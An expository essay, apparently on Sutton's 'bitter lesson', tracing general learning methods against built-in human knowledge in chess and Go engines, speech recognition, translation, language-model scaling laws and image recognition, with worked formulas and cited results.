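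DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. A policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves. It learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, and DeepMind then improved it through self-play. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, which supplied the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

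AlphaGo still relied on human games and on some hand-designed inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used neither. It started from random play, used a single network to choose moves and evaluate positions, and no longer played random games to the end. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind still built in one fact about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so each position gave the network eight training examples instead of one.

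### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero applied the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver and colleagues removed the rotations and reflections, which do not work in chess because pawns only move forward. They used nearly all the same settings for the three games but trained a separate network for each.

In the formulas below, $\mathbf{p}$ stands for the network's move probabilities and $v$ for its estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The search begins at the current position and runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then uses this value to update the average for every move along the path. At each step it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

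$$Q(a) + c \, p(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $n(a)$ is the number of simulations that chose it, $N$ is the total number of simulations at that position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and $c = 1$. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.1 and 70 visits, for a total of 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.3, an average value of 0.2 and 20 visits, for a total of 0.34, so the next simulation tries B. As B's visits accumulate, its second term shrinks, and whether the search keeps choosing B depends more on its average value.

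Suppose that after 800 simulations the search has visited A 200 times, B 560 times and a third move, C, 40 times. The visit shares, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. During training, the program picks its move at random according to these shares, which keeps the games varied. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result $z$. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

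$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c' \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the network's estimate toward the real result. If the network predicts 0.1 and the player to move wins, this term is 0.81. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities toward the search's visit shares. With the numbers above and a probability of 0.2 for C, this term is about 1.10, and it would fall to about 0.75 if the probabilities matched the shares exactly. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

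The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network. Playing the games takes most of the compute. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, to play the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. The chess run took nine hours, so one chip would have needed about five years to play its games.

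### The matches and the dispute over them

Each 100-game match gave both programs one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

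Elo ratings express such scores as differences in playing strength. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 in chess therefore imply a lead of about 100 Elo.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero's search suited its evaluation, which was rich but sometimes wrong. The search averages evaluations, which tends to cancel out errors, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree. The researchers also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

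Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the match conditions. The Stockfish version was a year old, and the fixed minute per move prevented it from saving time for difficult positions. It ran on 64 threads, far more than its developers had tested properly, with only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. That memory could hold roughly 100 million positions, while Stockfish examined about 4 billion per move. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so nobody could say exactly what an equal match would be.

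DeepMind addressed most of these objections when it published the work in *Science* a year later. In a new match of 1,000 games, with normal time controls and 32 GB of memory for Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo, roughly half the original gap. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish. It was therefore clearly stronger than Stockfish, but by less than the original match had suggested.

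### What AlphaZero still received from people

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and used them in every simulation to work out the next position and recognise the end of a game. DeepMind also chose the format of its inputs and outputs. For chess, the input represented a position as 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, covering the last eight positions, castling rights and similar details, and the output represented a move as one of 4,672 possibilities. DeepMind also set the amount of random exploration for each game, based on its typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

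Most of this defines the game rather than telling the program how to win. The exact format for representing moves doesn't seem to have mattered much. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of moves with a plain list in chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost the same. The most important human contribution was probably the search itself. It is general enough to work in three games, but it depends on a perfect simulator, which few problems outside games have.

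In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero could search without the rules of the game. One part of its network turns the current board into a list of numbers, and a second part predicts how a move would change that list. A third part uses the list to predict the best moves and the likely result. Training adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions several moves ahead match what happened in the game. The list doesn't have to resemble a chessboard, as long as it leads to the right predictions.

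MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go, and the same method set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. It still had to be given the legal moves on the actual board and the winner at the end of each game. It also had to play the real game millions of times to learn.

### Stockfish takes up learning

DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero, so volunteers rebuilt it as Leela Chess Zero. Leela beat Stockfish in the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish won the title back that summer, still using its handcrafted evaluation, and adopted a neural network in August.

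The network had to run on an ordinary processor, because Stockfish's strength depended on evaluating tens of millions of positions per second. Stockfish's developers borrowed the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) from shogi programmers. Its main inputs are on-off switches, each standing for a fact such as "the white knight is on f3 while the white king is on g1". The first version had about 41,000 switches, of which at most 30 were on at once. Each switch has its own column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns for the switches that are on.

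When a knight moves from g1 to f3 during a search, only two of the network's inputs change. The program keeps two running totals, one from each player's side, and updates each by subtracting the column of weights for the knight on g1 and adding the one for f3. This changes about 1,000 numbers in all, although the first layer has more than 10 million weights. When a king moves, every input tied to that king changes, and the program has to recompute one of the totals. The remaining layers are very small. This design let the program use a learned evaluation and keep its fast search.

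Stockfish's developers tested the new NNUE evaluation against the handcrafted one over 60,000 games. NNUE won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo. AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish had implied a lead of about 100. AlphaZero's designers had noted that neural networks had never been able to compete with fast handcrafted evaluations in alpha-beta programs, but NNUE did so within three years.

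Much of the training data came from Leela, a descendant of AlphaZero. Leela is now the main source of the knowledge in Stockfish's evaluation, which experts once wrote by hand. For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions that Stockfish had evaluated. They removed the handcrafted evaluation completely in Stockfish 16.1. For version 17, they called Leela's open data "essential" for training Stockfish's networks, and by version 18, according to its notes, that data amounted to over 100 billion positions. Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

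People still supply a lot of chess knowledge in other parts of Stockfish. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The search also contains many refinements written for chess. People propose changes, and the developers choose among them by playing huge numbers of test games. By version 16, Stockfish's testing system could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

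### Chessformer

Leela's developers have also built knowledge of chess into their network. It originally used convolution, which combines information from neighbouring squares. This suits chess badly because a queen or bishop can act across the whole board. The developers later switched to a transformer, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found that the transformer's playing strength depended heavily on how it represents the positions of the squares.

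Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, treat each of the 64 squares as a token and add a set of numbers, $B$, to the attention scores:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right) V$$

$B$ has one number for each pair of squares, which the network computes from the current position by mixing learned templates. In one example, the ordinary attention scores for a white rook on c1 highlighted important pieces, while $B$ highlighted the squares a rook could reach. Combined, they highlighted a pinned black knight on c5. Nobody wrote the movements of the pieces into $B$, but the design builds in the assumption that relations between squares matter and that they change during a game. Monroe and colleagues describe the design as specialised to chess.

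One test compared a Chessformer of 191 million parameters with an older convolutional Leela network of 195 million, using Leela's search and the same hardware for both. Over 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the Chessformer was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo. This was a large improvement, given that Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

The match can't show how much of the benefit came from the transformer and how much from the chess-specific addition. To isolate the addition's effect, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks that differed mainly in how they represented position.

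| Position method | Parameters | Compute per evaluation (million FLOP) | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each square | 3.67 million | 210 | 61.0% | 0 |
| Fixed bias for each distance between squares | 3.67 million | 210 | 63.2% | 40 |
| Chessformer's bias | 4.01 million | 228 | 64.2% | 83 |
| Chessformer's bias, smaller network | 2.51 million | 131 | 61.5% | −4 |

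The chess-specific bias added about 40 to 80 Elo, and it let a network match the plainest method with about 60% of the compute. But these results come only from networks of about four million parameters or fewer. They don't show whether a plain transformer would catch up at 191 million parameters, where it would have more capacity to learn these relations by itself.

Leela won three TCEC events with Chessformer networks: the 32-program Cup 11, where it beat Stockfish in the final, and Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, which had around 40 entrants each. Stockfish has won the next five Cups and the next two Swiss events, according to Chessdom, a chess news site. It also beat Leela in ten of the eleven championship finals from season 18 to season 28, scoring 57.5 out of 100 in the last of these, in 2025, according to Chessdom's *Chess News*. Stockfish's margin in these ten finals ranged from 4 to 17 wins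 and did not clearly shrink over time, though the openings and hardware also changed. Leela did not reach the final of season 29, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish won that final against a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 for its twelfth title in a row.

Chess doesn't fit a simple version of Sutton's claim. The general method beat handcrafted evaluation so thoroughly that Stockfish's developers deleted their handcrafted code. But a hybrid of learned evaluation and specialised search has kept its lead for six years, even as both it and its rivals used far more data and compute.

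### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, the strongest programs still follow AlphaZero's approach. David Wu's KataGo (2019) learns through self-play with tree search, but Wu added some knowledge of Go, such as inputs that mark groups close to capture. He estimated that his changes cut the compute needed about fifty-fold compared with similar programs, and that much of the reduction came from changes that would also work outside Go.

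KataGo plays far better than any human, but it has a serious weakness. Starting in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering them into positions that KataGo misjudged, although it was not a better Go player. In the most successful attack, the program lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring while playing elsewhere. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

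People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

The probable cause is a gap in the training data. In self-play, a program practises only in positions that its own style of play produces, and these seldom include large rings. Search does not correct the resulting errors, because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. A program can therefore beat every human in ordinary play and still make errors that a beginner would notice.

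KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made ring positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. Since the transformer was also vulnerable, convolution's focus on neighbouring points can't fully explain the weakness.

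## Speech, translation and language

Programs for speech and text have always depended on people, because no rules determine whether a program has understood a sentence in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won. The rules of chess let AlphaZero produce its own training data. For speech and text, experts at first wrote down what they knew about sounds and grammar, and later programs learned from recordings and documents that people had made. In the 1970s, recognising sentences about a single subject with a vocabulary of a thousand words was a major research achievement. A single network can now translate, write programs and answer medical exam questions.

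### Speech recognition

One of Sutton's examples is a 1970s contest sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sutton wrote that statistical methods beat entrants that relied on human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, but the people involved recorded a less clear-cut result.

The programme began in 1971 and aimed to build, within five years, a system that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes Hearsay-I (1972), which his group at Carnegie Mellon University built. The system had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which proposed and checked guesses about the sentence. When the subject was chess, it used the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense.

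Dragon (1974) replaced the modules with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a sequence of unobserved states, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state and a probability of producing each kind of measured sound. The recogniser searches for the most probable sequence of states, given the recording.

Suppose the word "see" has two states, S and EE. S repeats with probability 0.6 and leads to EE with probability 0.4, while EE always repeats. S produces a hiss with probability 0.8, and EE produces a hiss with probability 0.1 and a hum with probability 0.7. The recording contains a hiss, another hiss and a hum, each one slice long. The path S, S, EE has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.108. The path S, EE, EE has a probability of about 0.022, so the recogniser selects the first path,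 in which S lasts for two slices.

Dragon put pronunciation and grammar into one large network of states and searched every path. Across a range of tasks, it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy (1976) kept the single network, dropped the transition probabilities and followed only the paths that scored close to the best one. It misunderstood 5% of sentences in the 1,011-word task and met the target. Hearsay-II, which kept separate modules, misunderstood 16% with the same simple grammar and ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

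The system that met the target was a hybrid that ran a fast search over a network full of hand-written knowledge. Reddy presented the programme as a rare case in which adding knowledge made an AI system both faster and more accurate. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, remembered it differently and called Dragon clearly the best entrant. He led IBM's speech group, which attended the meetings but did not compete. He also pointed out that the task was easy, because its grammar had a perplexity of about 2, meaning that the recogniser in effect chose between two equally likely words at each point.

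What happened afterwards supports Sutton better than the contest does. Jelinek's group at IBM treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording $A$, the recogniser looks for the words $W$ that maximise

$$P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor, given by the acoustic model, is the probability that these words would produce this recording. The second, given by the language model, is the probability that anyone would say these words. If the acoustic model gives "ship's import" a probability of 0.006 and "ships in port" 0.004, and the language model gives them 0.00001 and 0.001, the product is about 67 times higher for "ships in port".

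One of IBM's linguists offered to "just make a little grammar" for the language model but never did. The group instead counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a collection of text. These counts alone would give any unseen three-word sequence a probability of zero, so the group used a weighted average of the frequencies for three words, two words and one word. For example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and frequencies of 0, 0.02 and 0.001, the probability is 0.0061. The researchers expected information about parts of speech to improve these predictions, but it did not.

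Hidden Markov models then dominated speech recognition for decades. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) credits the field's progress mainly to this statistical framework, along with far more compute and data. Around 2010, deep neural networks took over matching sounds to the model's states, while the rest of the hidden Markov model was kept. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that this change cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Engineers had spent years refining sound measurements to suit the older method, but with neural networks they went back to rawer measurements and let the network find its own features.

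OpenAI's Whisper (2022) replaced the chain of separate speech-recognition components with one transformer, trained on about 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. Models specialised for LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, still beat it on that collection, but Whisper made about half as many errors as they did across a more varied set of recordings. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used Whisper to transcribe videos for the translation contest described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, but had to fall back on an older version when the newer one invented text. Speech was the hardest material to translate in the contest, probably because of transcription errors.

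### Translation

In 1987, IBM's group applied the same formula to translation, treating a French sentence as a garbled English one and searching for the most probable English original. They trained the system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French when they began. A reviewer rejected their first results in 1988 with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science."

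Later systems translated whole phrases. As *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) explains, they gave each candidate translation $t$ of a sentence $s$ a weighted score:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(s, t)$$

Each $h_m$ is a feature, such as the logarithm of a phrase's translation probability, and each $\lambda_m$ is its weight. Suppose a system is translating "the red car" into French. "La voiture rouge" scores −1.0 on the translation model and −2.0 on the language model, while "la rouge voiture" scores −0.8 and −5.0. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the totals are −2.0 and −3.3, so the system picks "la voiture rouge", which has the correct word order. Developers trained the models for phrases, word order and the target language separately and combined them only at the end.

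Progress came mostly from people inventing more features, a trend that Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, labels "feature engineering". Some researchers went further and built grammatical trees into their systems. In an earlier talk of the same name, Sennrich (2016) compared three kinds of English–German system on one test set. Edinburgh University built all of them except the neural system of 2015, which came from Montreal, and the 2018 talk added the last figure. The scores are in BLEU:

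| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Grammar-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

Knowledge of grammar helped, since grammar-based systems overtook phrase-based ones in 2015. A year later, the neural system beat the grammar-based one by 2.6 points and the phrase-based one by 3.2. Neural systems took the lead because of their training data as well as their method. In another English–German test, neural networks trained only on translated sentence pairs scored 23.6, while a grammar-based system scored 24.4. When Edinburgh's researchers also trained on ordinary German text paired with a network's English translations of it, the score rose to 26.5.

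*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) tested recurrent networks on English–French translation, where a phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 33.30. A single recurrent network scored 26.17, or 30.59 when given the English sentence in reverse, which put the first English words closer to the first French ones. Five such networks together scored 34.81. Reversing the sentence was a hand-designed workaround for a weakness of recurrent networks, and the transformer made it unnecessary by linking any two words in one step.

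On the same English–French test, Google's recurrent system scored 39.92 after about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of training. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues scored 41.8 with $2.3 \times 10^{19}$, about a sixth as much. On English–German, the two used the same amount of compute, and the transformer scored 28.4 to the recurrent system's 24.6.

BLEU measures only overlap with a human translation, so part of these gains may be misleading. People rated Edinburgh's 2016 neural system 13% better than a commercial online translator for fluency, but only 1% better for preserving meaning. The system mistranslated the German word "Schläger", which can mean an attacker or a racket, and wrote that a man "was attacked again by the racket". *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (2017) found that neural systems did badly on very long sentences.

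### Scaling laws

Once developers were training the same architecture at many sizes, they could measure how much each increase in size was worth. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token. The loss followed a power law over the whole range:

$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

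Here $C$ is the training compute, divided well between a larger network and more text, and $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much compute. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so people can extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's exact shape, such as its number of layers for a given number of parameters, mattered little. The choice of architecture did matter, since recurrent networks predicted early tokens in a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

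To apply the law, a developer has to convert compute into parameters and text. Training takes roughly

$$C \approx 6 N D$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes slopes for both the parameters and the hidden values.

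Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula for the loss has a floor that no amount of compute can remove:

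$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Suppose a laboratory has $10^{24}$ FLOP to spend on training. Training a network of $N$ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes $6 \times 20 \times N^2$ FLOP, so the laboratory could train about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens of text. At the ratio used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which was only about 1.7 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train 313 billion parameters on about 530 billion tokens. The loss formula predicts 1.92 for the first plan and 1.95 for the second. Either plan would take about 12 days on a thousand chips that each sustain $10^{15}$ operations per second.

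Small differences in loss can matter a lot. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Later researchers corrected both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's papers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's group leaving the token vectors out of its parameter counts, which distorts results for small networks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the constants in Hoffmann's formula fit his group's own data poorly. The corrected constants still supported a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter.

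That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, which is often the wrong goal. A company that will run its model billions of times saves money by training a small network for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The laws also don't predict which skills a model will acquire at a given loss, and their constants change with the architecture and the text. Forecasters need more than these laws, which only describe the effect of adding compute when everything else stays the same.

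### General models against specialised ones

If loss falls predictably with scale, a very large general model might beat a smaller one trained for a single field. Finance provided an early test. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg published BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on text that was about half financial. By the $6ND$ rule, training it took about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in the same month.

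Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. GPT-4 answered about 76% of multi-step questions about company reports correctly, and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT scored slightly higher at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, with about 61 out of 100 to GPT-4's 57. A far smaller statistical model trained on labelled examples of this one task scored about 83.

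Medicine went through a similar cycle more quickly. Google adapted its language model PaLM to medicine, and the resulting Med-PaLM scored about 67% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5% in 2023. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, by Nori, Lee and colleagues, reported a score of 90.2% for GPT-4 with no additional medical training. Their method, Medprompt, used no steps specific to medicine. It found similar medical questions with worked answers, put them in the prompt, and took a vote over several attempts.

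Neither comparison isolates the effect of specialising, because GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. A fairer test compares a model with a copy of it that has had extra training in the field. Google did this with MedGemma (2025), a medical version of its open model Gemma 3. With 4 billion parameters, the general version scored about 51% on MedQA and the medical one about 64%. The medical version with 27 billion parameters reached 87.7%, within three points of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the cost per answer. Specialising helped a great deal at a fixed size, but a larger general model could still match or beat the result at a higher cost.

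The same pattern appears in translation, the transformer's original field. The 2025 WMT contest covered 60 systems, and professional annotators judged their output in 15 language pairs. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and came out on top in 14 pairs. Dranch (2025), one of the contest's organisers, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below general language models on every task.

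Most teams in the contest had themselves started from a general language model and trained it further for translation. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the best entrant in the restricted-resources category, was in that category's top group for 10 language pairs. It had the best automatic scores in the whole contest for all but one pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that human judges rated it considerably lower than the leading systems. A specialised system can learn to raise its automatic scores without translating better, so the older BLEU comparisons also deserve some caution.

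### Whether the knowledge comes in through the data

General language models have largely replaced hand-written grammars, but they learn from trillions of words that people wrote. Rogers argues that Sutton's essay leaves a "giant loophole" because it covers the knowledge that researchers build into their systems but not the knowledge in the training data.

Her argument rests on the difference between text and games. A chess program can generate as many games as it likes, choose which positions to practise and trust every result equally. Text has to come from people, its quality depends on why they wrote it, and developers can only use what exists. Text written by a model still depends on people, because the model learned from them. On this view, scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge, since larger models need more of it.

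Sutton partly agrees. In his 2025 interview, he said that language models use massive computation and are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He asked whether they would reach the limits of their data and be surpassed by systems that learn from experience.

Developers put great effort into choosing data. Rogers points to experiments in which developers add or remove groups of documents and keep the mixture that does best on selected tests. She compares this to writing rules by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples of a pattern instead of writing the pattern down. Large samples almost always contain the common patterns but often lack rare ones. Because nobody knows which are missing, developers end up fixing failures one at a time.

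The choice of training text can have a large effect. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) held the training recipe fixed and varied the text. Their best filter used a small classifier trained to recognise instructions and clear explanations, and kept only the top tenth of the documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text scored 6.6 points higher on MMLU than the previous best model with public training data, and used 40% less compute.

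Hand-made examples can matter even more. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 people to write example answers and rank the outputs of OpenAI's models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained on this material to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. No plausible increase in compute would have made a network of that smaller size as helpful if it had trained only on raw web text.

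In 1987, Jelinek's group paid for a large collection of English sentences with their grammar marked by hand, because it wanted to learn a grammar from data. It chose ordinary native speakers rather than linguists to mark them, because it believed that quantity mattered most and that errors would cancel out.

As with Brooks's labels, a good reply on Sutton's behalf is that the knowledge comes from the people who wrote the text, not from the system's designers. Researchers who trained on a 2009 web page explaining a court ruling did not need to know any law, and they used the same algorithm for law, chemistry and cookery. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon's team had to write a grammar for each task, and a larger vocabulary meant more work.

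The reply is convincing for pretraining but weaker for the later stages. The people who write model answers work for the developer, follow its instructions and often need expertise in the field. A developer who wants good legal answers may have to hire lawyers, much as chess programmers once hired grandmasters. The network still finds the rules itself from examples, but someone has to produce new examples for each field.

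Rogers's argument is stronger as a point about forecasting. If progress depends on human text as well as on compute, a trend in compute alone cannot predict it. Rogers thinks this dependence is unavoidable when modelling human knowledge, as opposed to physics or logic. Learning from experience would be an alternative, but she notes that if a company trained its customer-service chatbot by trial and error, its customers would suffer from the errors.

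## Image recognition

Researchers have measured how much data or compute a general method needs to overtake a specialised one in image recognition. In 2020, a Google team trained transformers and convolutional networks on collections of between 1.3 million and 303 million labelled images. The convolutional networks did better on the smallest collection and the transformers on the largest. Convolutional networks, the more specialised method in this comparison, had themselves displaced systems that contained far more expert knowledge eight years earlier.

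### From hand-designed features to AlexNet

Sutton recalls that early researchers thought of vision as a search for edges or for generalized cylinders, simple solid shapes that can represent limbs or handles. By the 2000s, most systems worked in two stages. A hand-written formula turned each picture into a list of features, and a learning algorithm sorted the lists into categories. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) names three well-known sets of features: SIFT, HOG and Haar cascades. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) divides the picture into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. A standing person produces columns of cells full of vertical edges, which a classifier can learn to recognize. Training on more photographs improved only the classifier, because the formula stayed the same.

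The yearly ImageNet contest tested image-recognition systems on photographs from 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million labelled examples for training. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its features from the pixels, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, more than 10 percentage points lower than that of earlier systems.

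KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) points out that AlexNet's design was old. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, and LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, had three. But AlexNet was much larger, with about 60 million parameters to LeNet-5's 60,000. Its designers could train that many because they ran the network on graphics processors and had ImageNet's photographs as training data.

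### What convolution builds in

At each position in the image, a convolutional filter multiplies its small grid of weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 and the filter has weights −1 and 1, the output is 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the change from dark to bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so does the 9. Backpropagation sets the weights, so nobody has to decide that a filter should detect edges.

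A convolutional network uses small filters, on the assumption that nearby pixels matter most to each other (locality). It reuses each filter across the whole image, on the assumption that a pattern matters wherever it appears (translation equivariance).

These two assumptions greatly reduce the number of parameters. A 3-by-3 filter for a colour image has 27 weights, however large the image is. A layer that linked every value in a 224-by-224 colour image to every point of an output grid of the same size would need about 7.6 billion weights. The drawback is that the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. With 3-by-3 filters, a point in the third layer depends on an area seven pixels wide, so designers shrink the grid between layers to combine distant parts sooner.

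### The Vision Transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed nearly all image-specific structure from the model and applied the transformer, which was developed for language processing, to images with as few changes as possible.

Making every pixel a token would cost too much, because attention compares each token with every other. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, which gives about 2.5 billion pairs. The Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead, so the number of tokens is

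$$N = \frac{224 \times 224}{16 \times 16} = 196$$

and the number of pairs is about 38,000. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a single learned matrix turns them into the token's vector. The network adds a learned position vector to each token and places one extra token at the front, whose final vector it uses to predict the category.

At the start of training, the position vectors contained no information about which patches were neighbours. By the end, nearby patches had similar vectors, and the rows and columns of the image were visible in the pattern of similarities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried supplying the layout by hand, with vectors that encoded each patch's row and column. In a quick test with five labelled images per category, the network scored 64.0% with these vectors, 64.2% with vectors that numbered the patches in order, and 61.4%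 without position vectors, so encoding the layout did not improve on numbering the patches.

For the main experiment, the team pretrained transformers on three collections: ImageNet with 1.3 million images, its larger version ImageNet-21k with 14 million, and Google's private JFT-300M with 303 million. They then trained each network further on ImageNet, measured how often its first guess was right, and compared the results with those of ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. The first two ResNet figures are approximate readings from a graph.

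| Images in pretraining | Transformer, 86 million parameters | Transformer, 307 million | Transformer, 632 million | Best ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | – | about 81% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% | about 85% |
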